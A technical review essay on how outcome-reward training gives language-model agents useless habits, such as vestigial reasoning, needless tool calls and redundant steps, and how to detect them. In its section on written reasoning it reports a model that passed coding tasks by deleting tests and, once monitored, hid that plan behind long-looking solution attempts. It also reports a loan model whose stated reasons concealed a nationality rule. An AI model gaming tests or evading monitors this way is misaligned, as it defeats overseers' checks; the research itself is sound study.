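| Updates | Attempts opening with E | Success after E | Success without E | Overall success | Success if trained without E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 80 | 70% | 80% | 31% | 65% | 59% |
| 240 | 88% | 93% | 48% | 88% | 93% |
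| 400 | 93% | 96% | 57% | 94% | 96% |
| 8,700 | 99% | over 99% | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |

E speeds up learning for about the first 100 updates. After that, the agent trained without E is ahead. Yet E never becomes less common, because its gradient stays positive while $u_1$ is above $u_0$. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would change how fast these events happen but barely affect their order, since it multiplies all three gradients by about the same factor.

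### Leftover and locked-in steps

How much the finished agent needs E depends on when training stops. After 400 updates, the agent relies on E, and forbidding it would cut the success rate from 94% to 57% because the agent has had too little practice without it. If training continues until the agent has learned U on both branches, it could drop E with no loss in performance. After 8,700 updates, the agent is most of the way to that point.

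With exact gradients, a locked-in step always becomes a leftover eventually, but real training may never get that far. When 99% of attempts open with E, 92% of groups of eight contain no attempt without it, and those groups provide no training signal for the other branch. But a language model uses the same weights on both branches, so some of what it learns after a listing probably carries over to attempts without one. E becomes a leftover sooner when more of that learning carries over.

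Leftover and locked-in steps both count as useless habits here, because the comparison is with an agent trained without the step. Deleting a step from a finished agent and rerunning the task will identify only the leftovers, because the finished agent does need its locked-in steps.

A more direct comparison is to retrain the agent without the step. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) did this in *Diversity Over Frequency* with an agent that answers questions about spatial relations in photographs and can zoom in on part of the image. The agent zoomed in on about 20% of attempts early in training and about 2% after 80 training steps, while its accuracy rose to 59.2%. An otherwise identical agent that could not zoom during training or testing reached 58.1%. Kim and colleagues conclude that zooming was a scaffold that helped the agent learn and then fell out of use. The evidence for this is weak, because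 a gap of 1.1 points could easily be a chance difference between training runs. The fall from 20% to 2% is clearer evidence that early tool use need not become a habit. However, this agent answered without zooming on about 80% of early attempts, so it had plenty of practice working without the tool.

Other habits do outlast the reward that created them. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that was first rewarded for using image tools and then only for correct answers. In the second stage it still made about three to five tool calls per question, whereas a model rewarded only for correct answers from the start stayed near one. We can't tell from the call counts whether the extra calls were left over from the first stage, locked in, or useful.

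Retraining also has a weakness, because the agent may do the forbidden work somewhere else instead of learning to do without it. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) cites evidence that, on classification tasks, models trained to answer immediately can beat models trained to reason in writing first, which would make the written reasoning useless for those tasks. But *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that three models trained with their thinking mode switched off drifted back towards it. In 94% of comparisons, the answers of the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, looked more like thinking after training than before.

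### Longer chains of steps

With more than two steps, delays in learning can compound. Li and colleagues built a chain of states in which the best action gives no immediate reward but leads towards a reward close to 1, while the alternatives give about half that immediately. The best action appears better than the alternatives only once the agent acts well in the later states. Until then its probability falls, even when the gradients are exact and the initial policy chooses evenly among actions.

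In this construction, the time to learn a state grows at least as the 1.5th power of the time to learn the state two places closer to the goal. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the state two places farther from the goal takes at least about 32,000, and the state two places beyond that takes at least about 5.6 million. The agent learns to make the earliest choices correctly last, and training reinforces the wrong ones in the meantime.

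Li and colleagues designed the chain as a worst case, so it is weak evidence of how long training takes on ordinary tasks. The slowdown is also specific to the plain softmax gradient. The natural policy gradient avoids it, and they note that this method underlies PPO, a widely used training algorithm.

### Is a model's written reasoning a leftover?

Caleb Biddulph (2025), in the blog post *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, makes a similar argument about the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. This reasoning gets some of the credit for a right answer even when the answer did not depend on it. At first, reasoning that mentions the right considerations tends to accompany right answers, so training reinforces it. The model may later learn to produce the answer directly, in a single forward pass (one run of the network, which yields one token). The reasoning then no longer correlates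 with reward, so training neither reinforces nor removes it, and it persists.

Biddulph uses this to suggest an explanation for an OpenAI experiment in which a model could pass programming tasks by deleting the tests. When trained only on the outcome, the model wrote short, open plans to delete them. When a monitor penalised such plans, the model wrote what looked like long attempts at a solution, then deleted the tests anyway. Biddulph speculates that the attempts that got past the monitor mostly began as genuine efforts and ended with the model deleting the tests unannounced, so training reinforced both the effort and the deletion.

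The more direct evidence comes from a loan-approval task. In *Do models say what they learn?*, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to recommend approving or rejecting applications. The hidden rule was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The model learned the rule within about 150 of the 300 training steps and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. Nationality appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, but never as a reason for the decision. Its stated reasons were income, age or job security, and it described the same small deficit as harmless for a Canadian and worrying for an American.

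At Biddulph's request, Arditi then made the model give its recommendation without writing any reasoning. Agreement with the rule fell from 99.5% to 73.6%, or to 81.3% when the prompt did not ask for reasoning. Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

This seems too strong to me as a reading of the numbers.

 

Half the applicants are Canadian, so guessing would score 50%. The model's accuracy was 0.995 with its reasoning ($u_1$ in the two-step model) and between 0.74 and 0.81 without it ($u_0$), so it kept between 48% and 63% of its advantage over guessing when the reasoning was removed. This puts the reasoning between a leftover and a locked-in step. A model trained to answer immediately would almost certainly learn a rule this simple, so the reasoning is useless by the retraining standard, even though this model partly relies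 on it.

Arditi and colleagues' own test supports the same conclusion. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, kept the reasoning fixed, switched the nationality in the application and asked for a new recommendation. About 85% of recommendations stayed the same, so the model was mostly following its written reasoning. When the model could add to the reasoning, 75% stayed the same, and when it had to rewrite the second half, about 37% did. A commenter replied that the nationality had already determined the recommendation, and that the model was using its own text as a convenient record of it. On this view, the model's reliance on its text is temporary and longer or more varied training would remove it, but nobody in the exchange ran that training.

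The design also weakens the evidence that the reasoning persisted without any reward. The model could earn up to 2 points for the right recommendation and up to half a point for correct formatting, which included putting its reasoning between tags. It could change what it wrote there, but leaving the section out would have lowered its reward.

The content did shift in the way Biddulph's argument predicts, though the changes were mostly small. Arditi and colleagues repeated the experiment with other hidden rules, based on attributes such as gender, education and income. The model tended to use an attribute in its reasoning more after training if using it had been associated with correct answers before training, and less if it had been associated with wrong ones.

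Commenters on Biddulph's post disagreed about how widely the argument applies. One doubted that vestigial reasoning is common when training rewards only outcomes, penalises length and uses the same kind of input as the later test. Another asked about problems too hard for a single forward pass, such as a twenty-line proof. Biddulph replied that a model might learn to do five lines' work at once and still write out all twenty. A third commenter reported a model that learned to inflate expense claims and kept doing so after the experimenter deleted its reasoning.

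Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably fix the problem but advised against one, because it might teach the model to hide more meaning in fewer words.

### What works against early habits

Exploration helps because the agent keeps trying the branch without E. Developers often add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over its choices. If the bonus holds $e$ at 0.7 instead of 0.98, the agent tries the branch without E fifteen times as often.

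An entropy bonus is hard to aim at the early steps alone. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *EPO* on tasks with more than 30 turns and a single final reward. A larger bonus on early turns barely changed the entropy there, because the same weights produce every turn, and the agents did worse than with a uniform bonus. Keeping entropy close to its past average worked better. On a set of simulated science tasks, it raised average success from 38.4% to 96.8% with PPO, but only from 81.6% to 83.8% with GRPO.

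Discounting, which shrinks credit with distance from the reward, also slows the formation of early habits. At a discount of 0.95 per turn, the first of twenty turns gets about 38% as much credit as the last. This gives the agent more time to learn the branch without E, but it slows the learning of useful early steps just as much.

A cost on steps can actually reverse the habit. If E costs $c$, its gradient becomes

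$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_E} = e(1-e)(u_1 - u_0 - c)$$

For a leftover, $u_1 - u_0$ is zero, so any positive cost $c$ makes E less common. With the plain gradient, this can be very slow. At $e = 0.99$ and $c = 0.01$, the gradient is about a thousandth as large as the one that first made E common.

GRPO makes it much faster. Suppose all eight attempts in a group succeed and only one skips the listing. That attempt earns 1 and the others $1-c$. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels $c$, so the attempt without the listing scores +2.65 however small the cost is, as much as a lone success among seven failures. (Some versions of the formula add a small constant to the standard deviation, which mutes very small costs.)

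Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, tested a cost of this kind on written reasoning. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by $\gamma^K$, where $K$ is the number of reasoning tokens and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. For a policy with success rate $p$ and average successful length $L$, the discounted reward is approximately

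$$p\,\big(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big)$$

If $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the policy with the higher success rate is preferred, and episode length matters only when success rates are equal. How close $\gamma$ must be depends on the policies being compared. A policy that always succeeds in 20 steps beats one that succeeds 99% of the time in 5 steps at $\gamma = 0.9995$, but loses to it at $\gamma = 0.999$.

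On school-level arithmetic problems, one model's responses became 22% shorter and another's 13% shorter, with essentially no change in accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues chose the strongest discount that did not reduce accuracy in training, and they warn that a policy that changes too fast can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

A small penalty on a locked-in step does little to remove it. After 400 updates in the two-step model, success is still 39 percentage points higher with E than without it, because the agent lacks practice on the branch without E. A penalty of 0.01 therefore hardly weakens the push towards E. A penalty above 0.39 would drive E out, but the agent would fail many times before it learned to work without it.

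In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained with tools came to call them even for trivial arithmetic, and that very few training attempts avoided tools. Their method makes the agent practise without tools in at least 2 of every 16 attempts. It also lowers the reward when the agent makes redundant calls, mainly on questions it usually gets right, because a uniform penalty could discourage tool use on hard questions where it helps. If a redundant call would halve the reward on a question the agent never fails, it lowers the reward by about 44% when 14 of 16 attempts succeed and by about 6% when only 2 do.

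Compared with GRPO, the method cut tool calls by 18% to 25% across three models and raised average performance by 7% to 10%. It also reweights individual tokens during training, so these gains cannot be attributed entirely to the forced practice and the penalty.

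## What have experiments found about useless habits in trained agents?

The oldest evidence comes from pigeons. In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where food arrived at regular intervals, whatever they did. Most of them developed a ritual anyway. One bird turned in circles between feedings, and another kept thrusting its head into a corner. Skinner called this superstition. He thought a bird happened to be doing something when food came, did it more often as a result, and so was more likely to be doing it at the next feeding.

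The psychologists John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and recorded what the birds did throughout each interval. Most of the birds ended up pecking just before food was due, even if they had been doing something else when food first arrived. Their behaviour varied more earlier in the interval, when food was unlikely. If chance pairings of behaviour and food had created the habits, each bird should have had its own ritual at feeding time, so accident was probably not the main cause of what Skinner saw.

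Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, found a similar ritual in agents trained to play a video game called Invest. The player collects coins and can hand some of them to one of three bankers, who disappear and later return with more. The green banker takes 3 points and pays back 5 after 30 game ticks. In all five training runs, the agent learned to invest with the green banker, run to a corner on the far right of the board, wait there, and run back when the banker returned. Waiting in the corner has no effect on the payout, and it lowers the score because an agent that waited beside the banker could reinvest sooner.

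Bontrager and colleagues suggest that the agent once wandered off after investing, happened to be in the corner when the payout came, and had little reason to change afterwards. But accident alone does not easily explain why all five agents went to the right-hand side (some to the top corner, some to the bottom). The behavior fits better with their other observation, that the run to the corner takes about as long as the banker's absence. The agent could therefore use its position to predict the reward. Early in training, the agents had learned to avoid all the bankers because investing loses points immediately, and they returned to the green one only once they could predict its payout. If the corner helped them do that, running there was useful during learning and became a waste of time afterwards. Retraining the agent with the corners blocked off would have tested this, but the experiment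 did not include it.

To show directly that sparse reward creates useless habits, an experiment would need a task with dozens of turns, an early step known to have no effect on the result, and agents trained with and without that step. Each of the language-model experiments meets only some of these requirements. They also study different failures (reacting to an irrelevant cue, wasting effort and collapsing into repetition), which may not have the same cause.

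### Needless searches triggered by a cue

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled of these experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model used in the loan-approval experiment, with GRPO on 1,000 questions. Half were factual questions, where a web search helps, and half were hard mathematics problems, where running Python code helps. The reward depended only on the final answer.

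In each run, they added one cue to all the factual questions. The cues included a tag with the word "reference", an instruction to put the answer between special markers, and the source label WEB_INDEX_742, which looks like a web index entry but carries no information about the question. After training, they gave the agent mathematics questions with and without the cue and measured how often it searched the web.

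| Cue used in training | Hard problems, with cue | Hard problems, without | School arithmetic, with cue | School arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| Answer-marker instruction | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

The arithmetic problems come from GSM8K, a benchmark that was not used in training. Before training, the model searched on fewer than 1% of the mathematics questions, even with a cue. The two versions of each question differ only in the cue, so the cue must cause the extra searches.

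With the web-index label, the searches were close to useless in the strict sense. On arithmetic, the search rate rose by 39 percentage points and accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The answer-marker instruction lowered arithmetic accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%. The search rate rose by only 9.5 points, which can't explain all of that drop, so this cue must have disrupted the agent's work in some other way too.

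It is less clear that credit assignment was at fault. During training, the cue appeared only on factual questions, where searching usually helped, so the agent deserved the credit it received for searching after the cue. It never met a case where doing so was pointless, and its error was in how it generalised to mathematics.

In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues also put the answer-marker instruction on some of the mathematics problems, which lowered the share of cued questions that called for a search. At 80%, one cued question in five was a mathematics problem, so the agent had chances to learn to ignore the cue. It still searched on 13.5% of hard problems with the cue and 1.8% without it. At 70%, the difference disappeared. A needless search isn't penalized if the answer is still right, which may be why a few counterexamples were not enough. However, the threshold is based on one training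 run at each level and a single cue.

Yang and colleagues attached cues that suggest programming, such as the first line of a Python script, to the mathematics problems. This did little to increase how often the agents ran Python on factual questions. Over the 30 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on hard mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. The proposed explanation is that the agents gained nothing from using Python on the mathematics problems, so they had no success to associate with the cue.

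The cue also has to suggest the tool. When Yang and colleagues attached the programming cues to the factual questions instead, searches on mathematics rose by at most 3.5 points. Both findings are plausible, but search was the only tool the agent learned to use well, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the results depend on the agent's competence with a tool or on something specific to search. A longer run in which the agent also learned to use Python would help.

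To remove the habit, they subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every tool call that a second model, GPT-5 Nano, judged unnecessary based on the question, the chosen tool and the agent's input to it. Searches on cued mathematics questions fell to 0.3% or less, and arithmetic accuracy with the cue rose to about 92%. However, the penalty results cover only mathematics questions, where every search counts as unnecessary, so an agent that never searched would produce the same figures. Results on the factual questions would show whether the agent still searched when it needed to.

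### Collapse into repetition

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe agents that end up writing nearly the same thing every time. They trained small Qwen models, most with half a billion parameters, on four tasks of at most five turns each. In the simplest task, the model chooses once between two slot machines, Phoenix and Dragon. Phoenix always pays 0.15. Dragon pays 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, so it pays more on average.

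Before training, the model wrote varied reasoning about what the two names might symbolise. After 150 training steps, its answers were near-copies of "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon", with no reason given. Wang and colleagues call this the echo trap, because the model trains on its own outputs, which become more and more alike.

Dragon is the right choice, so the template is a good answer plus some filler. The harm came later, when performance on the slot machines and on a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban collapsed after first improving. Attempts at the same task often began to earn nearly identical rewards before the collapse, which was an early warning sign. In one run on Frozen Lake, a game of crossing slippery ice, the spread of rewards dropped sharply around step 40 and the average reward collapsed around step 90.

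Wang and colleagues therefore trained only on the tasks where the agent's results varied most. On Frozen Lake, dropping the quarter of tasks with the least varied results delayed the collapse from about step 100 to step 140, and dropping half prevented it. *LiteResearcher* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar filter for a web-research agent, keeping only questions that the current model answers correctly on one to seven of eight attempts. Such a filter keeps the reward informative, but if all eight attempts open with a needless listing, it provides no evidence against that habit.

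The slot-machine task has one turn, so it involves no credit assignment across steps. *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case closer to a useless habit in a long task. An AI system directed the training of other models, including a 4-billion-parameter coding agent. In one version of the training, the agent averaged about 36 turns per attempt after 75 training steps and 76 turns after 125. The share of attempts with more than 70 turns rose from 7.8% at the start to 60.7% at step 125. Between steps 75 and 125, the agent's score on held-out repairs rose from 29.7% to 33.3%, so a developer who watched only the score would have seen nothing wrong.

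The extra turns look wasteful, but the evidence is indirect. Chen and colleagues count an attempt as an echo trap if it goes past 60 turns and earns no reward for correctness, which would also include a long, genuine attempt that failed. The longer attempts may have caused some of the improvement, or there may have been no real improvement, since chance could easily produce a rise of 3.6 points with 77 test tasks and eight attempts at each. The agent also trained on a shaped reward, which includes additions meant to guide its behaviour, so outcome reward may not have caused the growth in turns.

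Their attempt to shorten the runs went much worse. They multiplied the correctness reward by

$$1 - 0.3 \times \frac{\text{turns used}}{\text{maximum turns}}$$

In both versions that used this multiplier, the average attempt shrank from about 36 turns to a single turn, and the agent repaired almost nothing. A control version without the multiplier did not collapse.

The reported rewards may explain this. In one of the two versions, the one-turn agent repaired nothing but still received a correctness reward of about 0.91, presumably because the reward gave partial credit and most tests pass on untouched code. Assuming a limit of 100 turns, a perfect repair after 36 turns would earn $1 - 0.3 \times 0.36 \approx 0.89$, slightly less than the agent gets for stopping at once. The discount that Ayoub and colleagues applied to written reasoning avoids this problem because a wrong answer earns zero,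 however short it is.

### How much written reasoning is redundant?

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, tried to measure waste directly, in the reasoning that four models write while solving mathematics problems. They split each correct solution into steps. Then they cut it off after the first step, after the second and so on, and each time made the model answer immediately. If $k^\star$ is the smallest number of steps after which the model gives the right answer, and $N$ is the total, the redundancy of the solution is

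$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^\star}{N}$$

Across 1,880 correct solutions, average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%, depending on the model and problem set. In six of the eight combinations, the first step was enough at least half the time. Redundancy was lower on harder problems, but was still between 46% and 85% at the highest difficulty level.

So these models often keep writing long after they could have answered correctly. This doesn't show that 61% to 93% of the reasoning is useless, and there are several reasons to think the useless share is smaller.

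The count starts at one step, so if a model can answer straight from the question, every step after the first counts as redundant. In that case, the measure reflects how easy the problem is more than whether the steps are useful. The measure also uses the first correct answer. With 40 or 60 places to cut the solution, a model that is still unsure has many chances to guess correctly, even if it would be wrong again one step later.

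Zhai and colleagues repeated the test by having an outside model, GPT-4o mini, read the same shortened solutions. Redundancy was 31% to 60% in this test. For one of the models, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, it fell from about 91% to between 31% and 34%. The GPT-4o mini figures are probably also too high, because it can solve some of these problems unaided.

They also deleted steps one at a time, which changed the answer for at most 8.9% of steps in any combination. But if two steps do the same work, either can look unnecessary while the other remains.

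A more basic difficulty is that the measurement uses hindsight. Suppose a final check corrects a wrong answer in one attempt in ten. The check turns out to be redundant in the other nine, but an agent that never checked would be ten percentage points less accurate, so the check is a useful habit by the retraining standard.

A result from Zhai and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell in advance when a model can stop reasoning. They ended DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as soon as two consecutive steps contained the same final number. This cut the number of words by 68% but also lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often restates an intermediate number before it has finished.

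### Does outcome reward make overthinking optimal?

Zhai and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain the redundancy. In their model, a problem requires $K$ successful advances. At each step the agent can stop, write something idle, or try to advance, which succeeds with probability $p$. It earns 1 if it has made at least $K$ advances when it stops and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for length. According to the theorem, no policy with a finite expected length is optimal under this reward. They conclude that any reward that ignores length leads to overthinking, so developers must add some length penalty.

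The theorem is false if the agent can see its own progress. For example, when $K = 3$ and $p = 0.5$, an agent that keeps trying until its third success and then stops will succeed with probability 1, so no policy can do better. This agent needs only $K/p = 6$ attempts on average. Zhai and colleagues construct essentially the same policy in their proof to show that shorter policies can be improved.

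The proof mistakenly treats the number of successes as binomial once the number of attempts is known, as if the agent had flipped a coin a fixed number of times. An agent that stops at its third success has exactly three successes, however many attempts it took, so its attempts cannot all have failed.

The argument works better for an agent that cannot tell whether an attempt succeeded. Such an agent has to decide how many attempts to make without knowing how it is doing:

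| Attempts before stopping | Chance of at least three successes |
|---|---|
| 6 | 65.6% |
| 12 | 98.1% |
| 20 | 99.98% |

More attempts always help this agent, so if attempts carry no penalty, it should never settle on a fixed number of them. But the gains shrink quickly. Going from 12 attempts to 20 adds less than two percentage points, and a much smaller gain would be hard to detect in a real training run. Real models can often, but not always, tell whether a calculation worked, so they fall somewhere in between.

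Even for the blind agent, the theorem concerns extra attempts to advance and gives no reason to write idle text. Idle steps in this model are neutral if length is unlimited, but under a length limit they do harm because they take up room that an attempt could have used. Zhai and colleagues also class verification as idle, but a reliable check would let the blind agent see its progress and stop after six attempts on average.

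The zero-gradient result still holds that an outcome reward with no length cost does not discourage harmless filler. This does not imply that such a reward creates the filler, or that filler can never disappear without a length cost.

### When outcome reward removes waste

In several experiments, agents trained without a direct penalty on waste became less wasteful. When Wang and colleagues trained agents on Sokoban, the agents' reasoning shrank from about 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps, although no reward depended on its length. The reasoning seems to have contributed little in this task, since agents trained with it solved 21.5% of puzzles and agents trained without it solved 20.7%, a difference of two puzzles among 256.

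This comparison is valuable because it retrains the agent without the suspected waste. It shows that reasoning getting shorter is weak evidence that it is useless. On the slot machines, reasoning shrank from 66 tokens to 18, yet agents trained without it succeeded on 81% of choices between similar machines with new names, compared with 100% for agents trained with it. The training formula may be partly responsible for the shrinkage, because it divides each attempt's update by the number of tokens. Each token in a short successful attempt is therefore reinforced more strongly than each token in a long one.

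Outcome reward can also confine a habit to the tasks where it helps. When Yang and colleagues trained their agent without any cue, searching could earn reward on half of the training questions. Yet after training, the agent searched on only 2.4% of the hard mathematics problems, up from 0.4% before.

Hu and colleagues found that the same training removed one habit and kept another. They made three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images. Each learned from 2,000 demonstrations how to zoom in on an image and run code. The demonstrations that used a tool contained one call for the first version, two or three for the second, and four or more for the third. All three versions then went through the same 32 GRPO updates, with a reward only for the final answer. They tested each version on 6,431 questions, once with the tools available and once without.

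| Calls per demonstration | Stage | Attempts using a tool | Accuracy with tools | Accuracy without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | before GRPO | 67.7% | 59.3% | 59.7% |
| One | after GRPO | 75.0% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| Two or three | before GRPO | 58.5% | 47.4% | 62.1% |
| Two or three | after GRPO | 20.8% | 67.7% | 70.6% |
| Four or more | before GRPO | 50.6% | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Four or more | after GRPO | 5.4% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

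Before GRPO training, taking the tools away from the version that learned from four or more calls raised its accuracy by 20 percentage points. GRPO then cut tool use from about half of attempts to one in twenty, even though calls carried no penalty. The equation with $C - D$ predicts this drop when attempts with a tool fail more often than attempts without one.

In the one-call version, the tools made almost no difference to accuracy before or after GRPO, yet their use rose slightly, and the trained agent made a tool call in three quarters of its attempts. The average could hide calls that help on some questions and hurt on others, and noise could hide a benefit of a percentage point or less. Still, this is good evidence that an outcome reward can leave in place a habit that uses resources with no apparent benefit, if the habit does not lower the success rate.

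However, removing tools after training does not show how well an agent trained without them would have done. The attempts were also shorter than those of coding agents, with at most eight calls each.

After GRPO, the harmful habit was rare but no less harmful. Assuming that having tools available makes no difference on questions where the agent doesn't use them, each attempt with a tool lowered the chance of a right answer by about 40 percentage points before GRPO ($20.07/0.506$) and about 49 afterwards ($2.66/0.054$). The remaining tool calls may be hard to remove because the factor $I(1-I)$ in the equation is about five times smaller at 5% than at 50%.

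The number of calls probably did not make the tools harmful. The demonstrations with more calls also contained less reasoning before each one, averaging 623, 302 and 161 tokens in the three sets. From the set with four or more calls, Hu and colleagues kept the demonstrations with the longest reasoning per call, about a quarter of the training text. They repeated these to keep the total amount of training about the same. After identical GRPO, access to the tools raised accuracy by 1.2 points instead of lowering it by 2.7, and the direction was the same on all five sets of test questions.

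Part of that improvement came from the mix of examples. Overall accuracy with tools was 66.2% for the original set and 69.8% for the filtered one. A random selection with a similar mix of sources, tools, call counts and lengths reached 68.4%. The extra reasoning before each call therefore accounts for perhaps 1.4 of the 3.5 points.

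## How can one test which steps of a run mattered?

Retraining an agent without a step is the most direct way to learn whether the step is useless, but it takes a full training run and tests one habit at a time. Someone with a single finished run can use methods that take less compute, such as restarting the agent partway through, deleting a step and replaying the rest, swapping the step for another, or judging from the transcript. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a transcript cannot by itself establish a cause, because the transcript shows only that a step and a failure occurred in the same run.

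### Restarting before and after a step

The strongest test is to restart the agent many times from each of the states just before and just after a step, and let it finish each attempt on its own. The two success rates estimate the value $V$ of each state. If the step always leads to the same next state, the difference between these values is the step's advantage, which measures whether the step left the agent better or worse off than its usual choice would have.

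If the agent succeeds about half the time, detecting an effect of 10 percentage points takes 400 restarts by the $4/d^2$ calculation, or 200 from each state. A twenty-turn run has 21 states, counting the opening one, so testing every turn takes about 4,200 restarts. Many are short, but together they take about 42,000 turns, as many as 2,100 full attempts. Even then, about one of the twenty differences will exceed two standard errors by chance.

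Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used an average of only 331 restarts for each of 47 failed runs of a coding agent. They first restarted the agent eight times from every fifth step (every tenth after step 50). Where neighbouring success rates differed by at least 25 percentage points, they tested the midpoint, and repeated this until they had narrowed the drop to one step. They then aimed for 32 restarts on each side of the largest drop. At that sample size, two standard errors of the difference come to 25 points when the agent succeeds half the time. This is enough to find a step that caused the run to fail, but not to detect a habit that changes the success rate by 2 points.

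In a failed run, the drops in the chance of success must add up to the success rate at the start. If the agent normally repairs a bug in half its attempts, its chance of success falls by 50 percentage points over a failed attempt, either in one turn or over several. If the agent almost always fails, there is almost no drop to locate, and if it almost always succeeds, there are few failures to study. Only 21 of the 150 tasks that Shen and colleagues tried had between two and six successes in eight attempts.

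Restarting also has a blind spot for habits, because it compares a step with what the agent usually does. After 400 updates in the two-step model, 93% of attempts open with the listing, and success is 96% with it and 57% without it. The advantage of the listing is then

$$A = (1 - 0.93) \times (0.96 - 0.57) \approx 0.027$$

So comparing restarts from before and after the listing would show a gain of under 3 points, although forbidding the listing would cause a drop of 39 points. The stronger the agent's habit of taking a step, the smaller the difference between the two restarts, whether or not the agent needs that step.

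The restarts must also begin from the state the agent reached. Shen and colleagues reran the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and compared the outputs and changed files after each one. They reproduced 70 of 94 runs and dropped the rest because those runs' commands printed different values each time.

Matching files may not be enough to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Restored copies of a state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the random-number generator's position, and restoring it removed every difference. The final grade never changed, so the mismatch may often be harmless. But the experiment used a fixed script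 in place of a language model, and a model might react differently to an unexpected tool failure. More restarts would not fix a consistent mismatch, because averaging cannot generally remove a systematic shift (*Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, 2026).

Restoring states also takes time. *RippleCP* (2026), which saves a coding agent's files and transcript but not its running processes, took 9.7 seconds on average to restore a state. At that speed, 4,200 restores done one after another would take about 11 hours, not counting the time the agent needs for new steps.

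### Removing a step and replaying the rest

A much cheaper test keeps all the other actions as the agent recorded them. It asks whether the same actions would still have completed the task without this one. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, use it to label the steps of successful runs, mainly in simulated household tasks and online shopping. Their algorithm goes through a run from first step to last:

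1. If an earlier pass has already marked the step as redundant, move on to the next one.
2. Otherwise remove the step and find its dependent steps, meaning the later actions that the environment now rejects as impossible.
3. Replay the run without the step, its dependent steps and everything already marked as redundant.
4. If the task still succeeds, mark the step and its dependent steps as redundant. If it fails, mark the step as necessary.

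In one of their examples, the agent has to put a clean knife on a side table.

| Step | Action | Steps that become impossible without it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to drawer 1 | 2 | Redundant |
| 2 | Open drawer 1 | none | Redundant |
| 3 | Go to drawer 2 | 4 | Redundant |
| 4 | Open drawer 2 | none | Redundant |
| 5 | Go to the countertop | 6, 8, 10 | Necessary |
| 6 | Take the knife | 8, 10 | Necessary |
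| 7 | Go to the sink | 8 | Necessary |
| 8 | Clean the knife | none | Necessary |
| 9 | Go to the side table | 10 | Necessary |
| 10 | Put the knife down | none | Necessary |

Steps 2 and 4 inherit their labels, so eight replays are enough for all ten steps. No later step depends on cleaning the knife, because the agent can also put down a dirty one, but the task fails if the knife isn't cleaned. The replays need no language model. During training on the household tasks, this checking took 61 seconds per update, compared with 117 seconds for generating the attempts.

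The order in which steps are removed affects which ones look necessary. Wen and colleagues describe an agent that goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes out some clothes. The trip to the bathroom and the return are both unnecessary. But if the algorithm removed the return first, the agent would still be in the bathroom when it tried to take the clothes, so the return would look necessary. If the algorithm works from the front, it removes the trip to the bathroom first and can then remove the return too.

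Front-to-back order does not solve every such case. Suppose a coding agent flips a setting with a toggle command and later runs the command again to flip it back. Removing either command leaves the setting wrong, and the other doesn't count as a dependent step because it can still run. The algorithm would therefore mark both as necessary, even though the agent could have skipped both. If the agent installs the same package twice, the algorithm removes the first installation and keeps the second, whereas working backwards it would keep the first.

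A more serious limit is that deleting steps from a replay cannot test those that only gather information. Deleting a file listing can never cause a failure, because the listing changes nothing on disk and the recorded edit works whether or not the agent saw it. Wen and colleagues recognise this and mark all such steps as necessary by default. This is reasonable for household tasks, where most actions move or change something, but much of a coding agent's work is reading, so the default would leave many of its steps untested.

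The default does not fully solve the problem even in the knife example. The algorithm tests the opening of a drawer because it changes the environment. But the agent opened the drawers to look for the knife, and that search is redundant only for someone who already knows the knife is on the countertop. Training against such steps may teach the agent where knives usually are, but it may also discourage sensible searching.

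The method also works only on successful runs, because removing a step from a failed run cannot show that the step was necessary for success. For failed runs, Wen and colleagues train a small model on the labels from successful ones. Its judgments matched GPT-5.2's on about 85% of steps in failed household runs, but both models could be wrong where they agree.

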